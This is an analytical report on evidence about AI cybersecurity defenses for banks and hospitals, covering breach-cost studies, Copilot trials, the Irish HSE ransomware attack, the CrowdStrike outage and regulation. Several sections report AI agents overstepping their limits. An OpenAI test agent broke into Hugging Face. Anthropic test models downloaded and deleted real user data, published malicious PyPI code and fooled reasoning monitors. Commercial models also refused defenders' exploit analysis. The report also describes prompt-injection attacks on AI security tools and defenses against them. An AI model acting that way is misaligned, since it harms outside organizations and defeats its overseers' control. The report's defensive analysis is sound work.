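Because every organization in the study had a breach, the figure cannot show whether AI makes a breach less likely. AI can also lower the average cost per breach without saving any money, by detecting minor breaches that would otherwise be missed. For example, 100 banks without AI might notice ten breaches a year, each costing $5 million. Another 100 banks with AI might notice ten breaches of the same cost, plus ten minor ones costing $1 million each. The average cost for the second group would be $3 million.

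The error can also make a useful tool look harmful. Suppose banks without AI suffer five breaches costing $1 million each and five costing $9 million each, an average of $5 million. If AI prevented all the $1 million breaches, the average among its users would be $9 million.

Organizations that buy a lot of security AI probably also have more money, more staff and better backups, any of which could reduce the cost of a breach. IBM also treats "AI and automation" as one category. A simple script that locks an account after ten wrong passwords may count alongside a model that investigates alerts, so a bank that already has the script cannot tell from IBM's figures how much the model would add.

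The study's figures on speed suggest that faster containment explains only part of the $1.93 million cost difference associated with AI. Organizations took an average of 247 days to find and contain a breach. SecureWorld reports that breaches lasting under 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, while longer ones cost $5.65 million. Even if AI had brought every user's breach under 200 days, that would account for only $1.33 million of the difference, leaving $600,000 unexplained. The 200-day cutoff is crude, and AI may save money in other ways, but a gap like this would also appear if AI users were better run. Some of the $1.33 million may also reflect the size of the breach rather than the speed of the response, because a breach that spreads through many systems costs more and takes longer to contain, whatever tools the investigators have.

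IBM sells security software and advertises some of it on the same page as the $1.93 million figure. The data may still be accurate, but they don't justify IBM's claim that AI and automation caused the savings. The breaches also happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the study cannot show how well AI defenses work against the attackers of late 2026.

### Trials of AI for security staff

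Microsoft has used stronger study designs to test Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of a group of IT administrators and set everyone the same tasks. The tasks included working out how a policy setting would affect users and security. The administrators with the assistant were about 35% more accurate and 30% faster. In an earlier Microsoft laboratory trial using security incidents, people with the assistant finished 23% faster.

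Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people given the assistant were already better at their jobs. But the trials did not involve attacks on real networks, and most administrators do not work mainly on finding intruders.

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) used records from working security teams. They matched 89 organizations that had started using Copilot with 88 that had not but seemed about as likely to, based on their industry, country and Microsoft security products. They then compared how the time to resolve an incident changed in each group, using 95,522 incidents between March and August 2024. For example, if the adopters' average fell from 100 minutes to 77 while the others' rose from 100 to 110, the estimated effect would be a 30% reduction, because 77 is 30% less than 110.

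That is roughly what they found from the third month after adoption. There was no clear effect in the first two months, perhaps because teams needed time to learn the tool. The later effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and in one of their alternative analyses it fell to 23% and was no longer significant.

Bono and colleagues point out that organizations expecting the largest benefit are the most likely to pay for the tool, so their estimate would overstate the average benefit to organizations that have not adopted it. This is the most important caveat for an institution that is holding back, and a bank that has declined Copilot should therefore expect less than a 30% reduction.

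The study also measures time from when an analyst opens an incident, which at the imaginary bank was 12:30 a.m. If the analyst then needs 40 minutes to investigate and isolate the machines, cutting that time by 30% would mean finishing at 12:58 instead of 1:10, still 49 minutes after the attacker reached the second server at 12:09.

Faster analysts can get through more alerts. Bono and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Vectra AI that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved. A team that resolves 33 of every 100 incidents could resolve about 47 if it spent 30% less time on each. That is an improvement, but more than half would still go unresolved, and an attacker might be behind one of them.

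Speed is useful only if the analysts' decisions are right, and Bono and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Another Microsoft paper, *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), reports that 89% of the feedback on its AI's advice to analysts was positive. Analysts often cannot tell whether advice prevented damage, though they can judge whether it was clear and convenient. The results all date from 2024 and are a poor guide to how much time AI saves now, because models have improved so much since then.

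### Insurers' records

IBM's study covers only companies that were breached, but insurers also have data on companies that weren't. Marsh McLennan found that each additional 25% of computers covered by endpoint detection was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If that pattern held from no coverage to full coverage, the likelihood would fall by about 34%, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. At the imaginary bank, this would cut the yearly chance of a serious intrusion from 4% to about 2.6%, close to the 3% assumed in the original example.

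As with the other insurance findings, well-run companies may account for part of the link. The data on controls comes from companies' own answers to insurers, and a company that wants cheap coverage has a reason to overstate its defenses. The figure also measures how many computers have the software, not whether the software can block attacks or only raise alerts, and many cautious institutions are choosing between those two options.

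An insurer could get better evidence from its own records. Suppose it starts requiring endpoint detection in January, applying the rule to each customer at renewal. Customers who renew in February must install the software about nine months before those who renew in November. The renewal month has little to do with how well a company is run, so a difference in claims between the two groups during those nine months would be much better evidence that the software caused it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI defenses.

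The table ranks the main evidence by how well it isolates the effect of the tool.

| Evidence | Who was compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono and Xu | IT administrators with and without an AI assistant, chosen at random | 30% faster, 35% more accurate | No real attacks |
| Bono and colleagues | 89 adopters and 88 similar non-adopters | 30% faster from the third month | Measures time, not damage |
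| Marsh McLennan | Companies with more and less endpoint detection | 10% lower likelihood of a breach per 25% more coverage | Careful companies may install more |
| IBM | Breached organizations that used AI and automation extensively or not at all | $1.93 million less per breach | Leaves out organizations without a breach |

Ranking the evidence by how directly it measures losses almost reverses the order. The randomized trials provide convincing evidence about cause, but they measured office tasks. IBM measured financial losses without being able to establish what reduced them.

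### The Irish health service, 2021

On March 18, 2021, an employee of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. On March 31, the antivirus software on that computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware gangs often use to control machines and steal passwords, but did not block them because it was in monitor-only mode. This account comes from PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned.

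The HSE had also set the antivirus software on its servers to monitor-only mode. On May 7 the software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers, but the HSE did not notice these alerts until its security supplier emailed on May 12. Staff then ran scans, but the next day the supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. A hospital had warned that an attack seemed to be coming from the HSE, but the HSE investigated and wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source.

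The attackers launched their ransomware at about 1 a.m. on May 14. HSE managers estimated that it encrypted 80% of their IT systems. The HSE switched off everything else to contain it, and 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals canceled at least some services.

Two other organizations faced the same attackers that week and did much better. On May 13 a supplier warned the Department of Health, which brought in specialists to install endpoint detection and response software on most of its systems. It blocked the ransomware on nearly all of them. The hospital that had warned the HSE reset 4,500 passwords, changed its firewall settings and used security software it already had. PwC concludes that a similar response would probably have prevented the widespread encryption at the HSE.

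This comparison is good evidence that blocking can reduce harm, but people at both organizations had taken the warnings seriously before the software blocked anything. At another hospital, the antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on two machines but failed to quarantine the files. A supplier believed the software had dealt with the threat and told the hospital the risk was low. Four days later, the attackers encrypted the hospital's systems. If people wrongly believe an automated defense has worked, it may be worse than an alert that makes them investigate.

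Evidence from Ireland also supports putting basic controls first. The HSE had only 15 full-time-equivalent staff in its cybersecurity teams for more than 70,000 devices, and PwC found serious gaps in 25 of the 28 controls it considers most effective against ransomware. The HSE's antivirus software was far less capable than the AI defenses of 2026. PwC found the antivirus software badly configured on some workstations, so the monitor-only setting on the first computer may have been a mistake rather than a precaution.

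The attack also shows why the number of days to detection is a poor measure of harm. Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General calculated in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) that the HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, compared with an average of 207, and 130 days to recover, compared with an average of 70. But the HSE detected it only when the ransomware began encrypting its systems. Even counting the whole recovery, the attack lasted 187 days, which would put one of the worst attacks ever on a health service in the faster, lower-cost group in IBM's study.

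### Hugging Face, 2026

An OpenAI test agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company believes the agent was looking for the answers to a hacking test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The agent first took over a third party's system, then attacked Hugging Face from it.

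A language model that sorts security alerts helped detect the break-in, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then the agent had been moving through internal systems over a weekend. It had administrator rights within 13 hours, according to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*. As in Ireland, there were warnings before anyone stopped the attack. The alerts did not get a high enough severity rating, so nobody understood the full extent of the attack while it was under way, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

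Some of the protection came from ordinary controls. A list of permitted connections kept the agent out of a database, and a rule about which programs could run blocked a malicious script, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seem to be related to the test. The loss was small for such a deep intrusion, but AI detection explains little of that, because the agent apparently sought nothing else, and a criminal with the same access could have taken far more.

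Model safeguards did hinder the defenders. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to give a model large amounts of real attack code, but the commercial models it initially tried blocked the requests. According to noze, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which handled requests to analyze an exploit the same way as requests to launch one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and attack data inside the company.

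Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of days, but this is its own estimate, since nobody timed a human team on the same logs. More useful evidence comes from Intelliway, which reports that the analysis found four times as many exposed secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, as the first scan. An intruder could get back in with any working secret the company failed to cancel. If the AI found secrets that people would have missed, it reduced the risk of a second break-in, even though it came too late to limit the first.

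Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It hosts open models, so it benefits when companies use them, but the advice makes particular sense for regulated institutions. If a bank's risk team takes nine months to approve a model, the bank has to start the review well before an attack.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

To judge the value of faster containment, an institution needs to know how much harm an uncontained attack does. The best evidence comes from American hospitals. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studies patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly covers older people. It compares hospitals under attack with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. If the timing of attacks is close to random, the hospitals attacked later show what would have happened at the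 others without an attack.

Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

An earlier version of the study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Using the same kind of comparison, it found an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or 36%. Comparing with hospitals elsewhere in the same state instead gave an increase of 21%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. In the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, deaths in the hospital rose by 36% to 55%.

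The earlier version of the study found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving the hospital, a measure that appears to include deaths in the hospital. Some patients who died during an attack might therefore have died within weeks anyway, or the data may have been too noisy to show a lasting increase. The study is strong evidence that attacks disrupt care for very sick people, but weaker evidence about how many years of life patients lose as a result.

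In a hospital with 200 Medicare patients, an increase of 1.2 percentage points means roughly two or three more in-hospital deaths during an attack. About 4% of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in those six years, or roughly one in 150 each year. Suppose AI detection prevented a quarter of the attacks, as it does at the imaginary bank. Then 600 such hospitals using it would together avoid about one attack, and two or three deaths, each year.

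If the software also caused one equally disruptive outage a year among those 600 hospitals, it would save no lives on balance. Most wrongful isolations would be much shorter than a ransomware attack, which can disrupt a hospital for weeks. Attacks also became more common during the study period, so the benefit is probably greater now. But serious attacks on any one hospital are rare, so an AI defense must also cause serious outages very rarely to do more good than harm.

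### A trial with planted attacks

A trial using staged attacks would need far fewer hospitals than one relying on real attacks. It could include 50 hospitals that already have detection software. Each would run the software in monitor-only mode for six months and let it isolate machines for another six, in random order. In each period, hired testers would break in twice without warning, including at night and on weekends, and try to spread from one machine to the next without touching clinical systems. The Bank of England already runs a program, CBEST, in which testers attack financial firms' live systems.

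The trial would include 100 planted attacks in each mode. If staff alone stopped 40% of them before the testers reached a second machine, and automatic isolation raised that to 60%, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the trial would compare each hospital with itself, a rich hospital's better staff and backups could not explain the result.

Researchers would also record every healthy machine that the software isolated, how long it was offline and what care was delayed. The hospitals would be running their real services, so the trial would measure the tool's harms as well as its benefits. For another six months, fixed rules instead of AI could decide which machines to isolate. This would separate the effect of AI from that of automation, which IBM's category cannot do.

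Staff might be more alert than usual if they knew that a trial was under way, and the trial would not show whether stopping attackers early saves money or lives. To find out, supervisors could require every hospital that suffers a real attack to report what detection software it had, how many machines the software covered and whether it was allowed to block attacks. Researchers could then use the Medicare method to compare deaths at hospitals with and without blocking switched on. With only 74 attacks in six years, they would probably need to combine data from several countries or wait a long time for a clear answer.

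## How AI and automated defenses have failed

On the cautious view, a defense will sometimes do serious harm itself, and institutions that share a product will sometimes fail together. Both happened on July 19, 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's endpoint detection software crashed millions of computers. A defense can also fail by going beyond its assigned job, by acting on something an attacker has planted, or by blocking something harmless. A safeguard that works against one of these failures may do little against another.

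### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's software, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch every program and block malicious ones. A failure in the kernel stops the whole computer rather than just one program. Falcon's kernel component loads early in each startup so that it is running before most malware can start.

CrowdStrike sends Falcon small files of new detection rules several times a day, according to the company's *Technical Details* (2024). In February 2024 it introduced a new type of rule to detect attackers who abuse the channels programs use to exchange data. Its engineers defined this type with 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The mistake did no harm for months because the early rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never tried to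 read it. The rules used in testing also accepted any value for that input, which is partly why the mistake went unnoticed.

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value for the 21st input. The program that checks new rules approved them because it was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the missing 21st input, read memory past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

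CrowdStrike released a corrected file 78 minutes later. Computers that had been offline in the meantime were unharmed. Those that had crashed could not simply download the correction, because Falcon loaded early in each restart and could crash them again. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that someone had to repair each computer by hand, which took some organizations days.

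Computers at banks and hospitals crashed together because they ran the same product and received the same update at almost the same time, so no institution could learn from another's crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services. FCA's *CrowdStrike outage*, a review of British financial firms, also found that some affected firms supported important services at others, so the outage could disrupt a bank whose own computers kept working.

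Falcon is an automated security product that includes machine learning, but no frontier model caused the outage, and CrowdStrike describes the faulty rules as separate from Falcon's AI. The case shows what can happen when a defense has deep access, changes several times a day and runs the same version everywhere, not that AI makes bad decisions. An AI defense may well have all three features. A bad model update could also be harder to notice, because a model that has begun to overlook one kind of intrusion appears to be working normally, while a crashed computer is obvious within minutes.

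A staged rollout would have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, the file would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The other customers would have waited an hour longer for protection against a new attack technique, which seems a small drawback. CrowdStrike now releases these rules in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. Microsoft requires the security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually and watch for problems (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025).

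The rollback was quick but largely useless, because it only worked on computers that could start. Microsoft has since developed a way to remotely repair computers that cannot start. It is also helping suppliers move their software out of the kernel, which would limit what a faulty update can break. An expert quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive thinks the outage would probably have been much less severe if Falcon had run outside the kernel.

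A second supplier would have helped some institutions. Suppose each supplier sends out one disastrous update every ten years. A bank with one supplier loses all its computers once a decade, while a bank that splits its computers evenly between two suppliers loses half of them about once every five years. The second bank is better off only if either half can keep payments running alone. Some British firms have considered using different operating systems for the same reason, since the faulty file did not affect Linux or macOS.

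### What the outage cost

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) is the most detailed estimate of the losses. It covers direct losses at the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, and puts healthcare companies' share at $1.94 billion and banks' at $1.15 billion. Those two sectors bore 57% of the loss but earned 20% of the group's revenue. Parametrix expected insurance to cover at most 10% to 20% of the loss.

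Parametrix, which sells insurance against technology outages, published the estimate five days after the event, so the figure comes from a model rather than company accounts. It also leaves out smaller companies, public hospitals, and people who missed flights or operations. The analytics company CyberCube estimated only the insured losses, at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

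Tully and colleagues measured the effect on American hospitals by scanning their internet-facing systems, which they had already been doing every few hours to detect ransomware attacks. This let them compare July 19 with the two weeks before it. Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) showed disruptions. The researchers examined 1,098 affected services by hand and judged that 239 directly concerned patients, including fetal monitoring, medical scans and portals where staff read health records. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than two days.

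The timing makes the link to CrowdStrike convincing. One of the two scans by Tully and colleagues found 128 outages on July 19, up from an average of six a day beforehand. But the study covers only hospitals that use one company's health records software, and it cannot show which of them ran Falcon. A system that appears down from the internet may also still work inside the hospital. Tully and colleagues did not follow patients, so their data cannot show whether anyone was harmed.

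British financial firms seem to have fared better. The FCA found "minimal consumer harm" and reports that firms that had already mapped their most important services could restore those first. A bank can spend heavily on repairs while its customers notice very little, so this finding is compatible with Parametrix's figure for American banks.

### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company described the first three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added the fourth after a wider search. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

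Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a package of malicious code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most software written in Python. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it realized the accounts were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it could not abort its task.

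Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Reruns also suggested that the research model's decision to stop may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the research model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

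These were offensive tests, and the testers had removed the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack. The incidents therefore don't measure how often a deployed defense would overreach, but they show one way it could. Opus 4.7 treated a system as a permitted target partly because the system was reachable. Software that searches a bank's network for an intruder might make the same mistake with a supplier's server that accepts the bank's login details.

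Limited permissions would have been the best protection. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A bank could do the equivalent by giving the software login details that work only on machines the bank has listed. Rollback would have helped much less, because it cannot undo the copying of data. Switching suppliers offers little reassurance, because an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face that same summer. A staged rollout is meant to reveal such behavior where it can do no harm, but here the testing stage was connected to the internet.

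A second system that monitors the first could also help, depending on what it monitors. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behavior. But another set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. A monitor that checks which addresses the software contacts would be harder to mislead.

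### Hostile text in logs, files and emails

Researchers have begun to measure how often attackers can mislead an AI defense by planting text in what it reads. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) added hostile text to artificial security logs and had an older model, GPT-4o-mini, analyze them. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) added misleading text to malicious programs without changing what they do, then asked newer models whether the programs were dangerous. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) gave three small open models the job of running a network, using tickets and alerts that contained false instructions or fake approvals.

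The table shows the most successful type of attack in each log test, and the overall results for the other two studies.

| Study | What the attacker wanted | Success without protection | Success with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | A malicious log entry labeled harmless | 68% | 33% |
| Pandey and Bhujang | A summary that hides or plays down the attack | 96% | 38% |
| Choi and colleagues (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | A malicious program judged harmless | 86% | 43% |
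| Shayoni and colleagues | An unsafe change or disclosure | 82.5% | 0% |

Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions rarely worked. They never got GPT-4o-mini to label a malicious entry harmless, and they failed on all 35 programs that Choi and colleagues tried with Gemini. The models were much easier to mislead with false context, such as a note that seemed to come from a colleague with authority. Pandey and Bhujang report an average attack success rate of 26.6% without protection and 11.8% with the best protection, but those averages include types of attack that almost always failed, which a real attacker would avoid.

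The newer models GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did somewhat better. They often still called the programs malicious, but with less confidence and at a lower severity. That can be enough for an attacker to succeed if a busy team investigates the most severe alerts first. All of these models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so the rates are evidence of the weakness but don't predict how often a tool that a bank buys today would fail.

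Attackers are already trying this outside the laboratory. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware that told AI tools to ignore their instructions, though the attempt failed against the models tested. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes malware, which it links to North Korea, that carries 38 fake system messages intended to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes another developer who put text about nuclear and biological weapons into spyware, hoping that an AI model would refuse to read further. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. None of these accounts describes an attacker fooling a defense,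 but such a success would be easy to miss because the defense would raise no alarm.

Limited permissions work well against harmful actions. In the study by Shayoni and colleagues, the model could only propose a change. A separate program then checked the official records for an approval matching the device, the change and the time. A statement in a ticket that a manager had agreed did not count as approval. This check stopped all 240 attacks and let every approved change through, provided attackers could not alter the records. Banning configuration changes blocked every approved change, and 5% of the attacks still succeeded. Asking the model to be careful let 18% to 26% succeed, depending on the wording.

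A bank can't copy this check exactly, because there is no change request before an intrusion. It would have to approve some actions in advance, for example by letting the software isolate up to 20 office laptops an hour but never the payments server. These permissions can block a harmful action, but they can't help if hostile text causes the software to dismiss a real alert and take no action.

A second kind of tool is the better protection against a dismissed alert. Schneier points out that conventional scanners could still detect the spyware containing the text about weapons. Those scanners can be fooled too, since the text that Choi and colleagues added also got 10 of 39 programs past Windows Defender. But the text does not change how a program behaves, so software that monitors running programs may still catch it. Buying the same AI model from two suppliers would add much less protection,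 because text that fools the model at one bank will probably fool it at the next. For the same reason, manipulation can make many banks' defenses fail at once, a common-mode failure, without any faulty update.

A staged rollout offers little protection because an attacker can wait until the tool is in use everywhere. Rollback can reconnect a server that the tool isolated by mistake, but it can't undo what an intruder did during the hours when the tool missed the intrusion.

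### False alarms and who pays for them

In April 2010 an update made McAfee's antivirus software mistake a core Windows XP file for a virus. Affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections, and some hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients without serious injuries. Most false alarms do far less damage, but they can be very common because attacks and frauds are rare compared with ordinary activity.

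Suppose a bank processes a million payments a month, of which 500 are fraudulent. Its fraud model blocks 80% of the fraudulent payments and only 0.5% of the honest ones. That is 400 fraudulent payments and about 5,000 honest ones, so more than nine in ten blocked payments are honest.

If the average fraud is $400 and the bank would have to refund the victims, the model saves the bank $160,000 a month. If each wrongly blocked customer loses $40 in late fees and time on the phone, customers lose $200,000 a month. The bank gains from the model even though the model does more harm than good overall, and the bank's accounts won't show the customers' losses. At a hospital, patients bear much of the harm when software isolates the wrong computer, while the security team gets the credit when the software stops an intrusion.

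Giving the model narrower powers would greatly reduce the harm. If it could only pause a payment until the customer confirmed it by text message, and that inconvenience were valued at $2 per customer, the harm to honest customers would fall to $10,000. Quick rollback would similarly limit the harm from isolating computers. The software could reconnect a machine after 15 minutes unless an analyst confirmed the threat, though an attacker might learn to wait until the machine was reconnected.

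The bank could also block a payment only when models from two suppliers both flag it. If the second model had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the bank would wrongly block about 25 honest payments instead of 5,000, and stop 320 frauds instead of 400. In practice, both models would tend to flag the same honest customers, such as people who have just moved abroad, so the reduction in wrongly blocked payments would be smaller. A staged rollout would let the bank count these mistakes on a small share of payments first, if staff asked the blocked customers what had happened.

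### Recorded harm from defenses and from attacks

A single failure of a defense can do nearly as much harm as a very bad attack. Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate equals the cost of about 1,080 average breaches in IBM's study. A White House assessment put the damage from NotPetya, a destructive attack in 2017, at more than $10 billion worldwide. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that WannaCry, another 2017 attack, led to almost 20,000 canceled appointments in Britain's National Health Service and cost it £92 million.

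The hospital downtime caused by the faulty file can be roughly compared with the downtime caused by ransomware. Hospitals that fall back on manual procedures after a successful attack use them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Tully and colleagues found a median outage of 5.1 hours in one of their two scans. If all 759 hospitals had been down for that long, the total would equal the downtime from about seven attacks. Long outages pull the average above the median, and if the average was 15 hours, the total would equal about 20 attacks. From 2016 to 2021, ransomware hit about 27 American hospitals a year. The faulty file may therefore have caused between a quarter and three quarters as much hospital downtime as ransomware did in a typical year of that period.

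That comparison probably understates the relative harm from attacks. A hospital can postpone most work for five hours but not for 24 days. Attacks happen every year and have become more common since 2021, while an outage on the scale of July 2024 is exceptional. Researchers have found more deaths among hospital patients during ransomware attacks, and the CrowdStrike study has no comparable finding. Over several years, attacks have almost certainly done much more recorded harm than defenses have.

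The record may still understate the future risk from AI defenses. Software in monitor-only mode cannot isolate the wrong server, so its clean history is weak evidence of how it would behave with more power. When hostile text makes an AI defense ignore an intruder, investigators may record an ordinary breach, and a customer whose payment failed may never report it. But CrowdStrike has fixed the fault behind its outage and now releases such rules in stages, so the record may overstate the risk of an exact repeat.

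Years without an accident are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If a supplier has gone ten years without a disastrous update, a bank can conclude with 95% confidence only that such updates happen less often than about once every three years. A supplier with 10,000 customers provides little more evidence than one with ten if every update reaches all customers on the same day.

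## Who holds back, and whether regulation is the reason

Most of the breached organizations in IBM's 2026 study had adopted AI or automation in their security operations, but one in four had not. The year before, 27% used no AI to detect attacks, 44% made limited use of it and 29% used it extensively, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*.

Among all organizations, the share without AI could be higher or lower, because AI may prevent some breaches and reveal others. IBM's category includes simple automation, so some of the remaining three quarters may have no AI defense either.

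IBM's figure covers breaches that predate Mythos Preview, so the price of the 2026 frontier models and the limits on who could use them cannot explain it. Ordinary detection software was available to anyone who could pay for it.

### Not used, used in part, and used without authority to act

A bank might install AI detection software on only half its computers, or install it on all of them but let it only raise alerts. Either bank is holding back and might say it makes "limited use" of AI, but their weaknesses differ. The first may never detect an intruder on an uncovered machine, while the second detects the intruder but has to wait for an analyst to act.

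The best figures on how much authority institutions give AI come from a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the FCA published on October 26, 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms used AI. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents. All of that 80% apparently used agents to support people's decisions, 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for some actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement.

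A firm can have several kinds of agent, so these groups can overlap. The share of firms with an agent that can act is between 46%, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 70%, if they don't overlap at all. The remaining firms with AI agents, between 10% and 34% of all firms, have only agents that advise.

| Situation | Best available figure | Who it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | About 25% | Breached organizations, AI or automation in security, 2026 study |
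| Used in part | 44% | Breached organizations, AI for detection, 2025 study |
| Used without authority to act | 10% to 34% | UK financial firms, AI agents for any purpose, 2026 |

The last row is a weak guide to AI defenses because the most common agents in the UK survey help with office work and programming. An assistant that summarizes meetings doesn't need the ability to isolate a server. It is more relevant that no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as making payments or executing trades. Firms unwilling to let an agent make payments may well also hesitate to let one disconnect a payments server. The two regulators also caution that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole industry.

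No comparable survey seems to exist for hospitals or power utilities, and the published figures do not compare large institutions with small ones. This gap is serious because 62% of the AI-driven attacks in IBM's study hit critical infrastructure sectors, most often finance and energy. A supervisor who wanted to know how many rural hospitals run detection software in monitor-only mode would have to survey the hospitals directly.

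### American banks and model risk

American banks learned to review their models from SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by two bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Banks were to list their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and keep checking them in use. Validation meant checking whether the design made sense and comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes. A bank that bought a model was to get evidence from the supplier that the model worked, even if the supplier kept the details secret.

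Detection software that gives each login a probability of being malicious fits that definition fairly well. A language model that summarizes logs fits it less clearly, so a cautious bank may spend weeks deciding which review applies.

Comparing predictions with outcomes works well for loans, because a bank soon has thousands of repayments and defaults to study. Serious intrusions are much rarer. At a 4% yearly chance, the imaginary bank would wait 25 years for one on average. Its validators would have to use staged attacks or minor incidents instead, and a team used to checking credit models may not know how to do that. If the supplier changes the software every week, the validators also have to decide which changes need a new review.

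Regulators can revise such guidance, which is not law, or exempt some kinds of AI from it. But a bank that copied the requirements into its internal policy years ago will follow them until it rewrites the policy.

The UK has similar principles for banks' models. In October 2025 the PRA discussed with 21 firms how to apply them to AI (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The trade publication QA Financial reports that the PRA's discussions with industry showed support for the current frameworks as well as concerns about model governance. This is some evidence that UK firms do not regard the rules as the main obstacle, though a bank may be reluctant to complain about rules to the regulator that enforces them.

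### The EU's rules

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess and approve every change to their computer systems. They must also keep a register of their technology contracts and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. A firm that buys an AI defense therefore has a good deal of work to do before switching it on, and a small bank has to do much of the same work as a large one.

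DORA also pushes firms toward faster defense. It requires them to detect unusual activity promptly and mentions automated isolation of affected systems as an option. Its detailed rules require automated scans for flaws at least weekly on systems that support critical functions. They also let a firm make an emergency change before completing its assessment and approval. DORA is therefore not the only reason a bank would wait for its next committee meeting while attackers are using a flaw.

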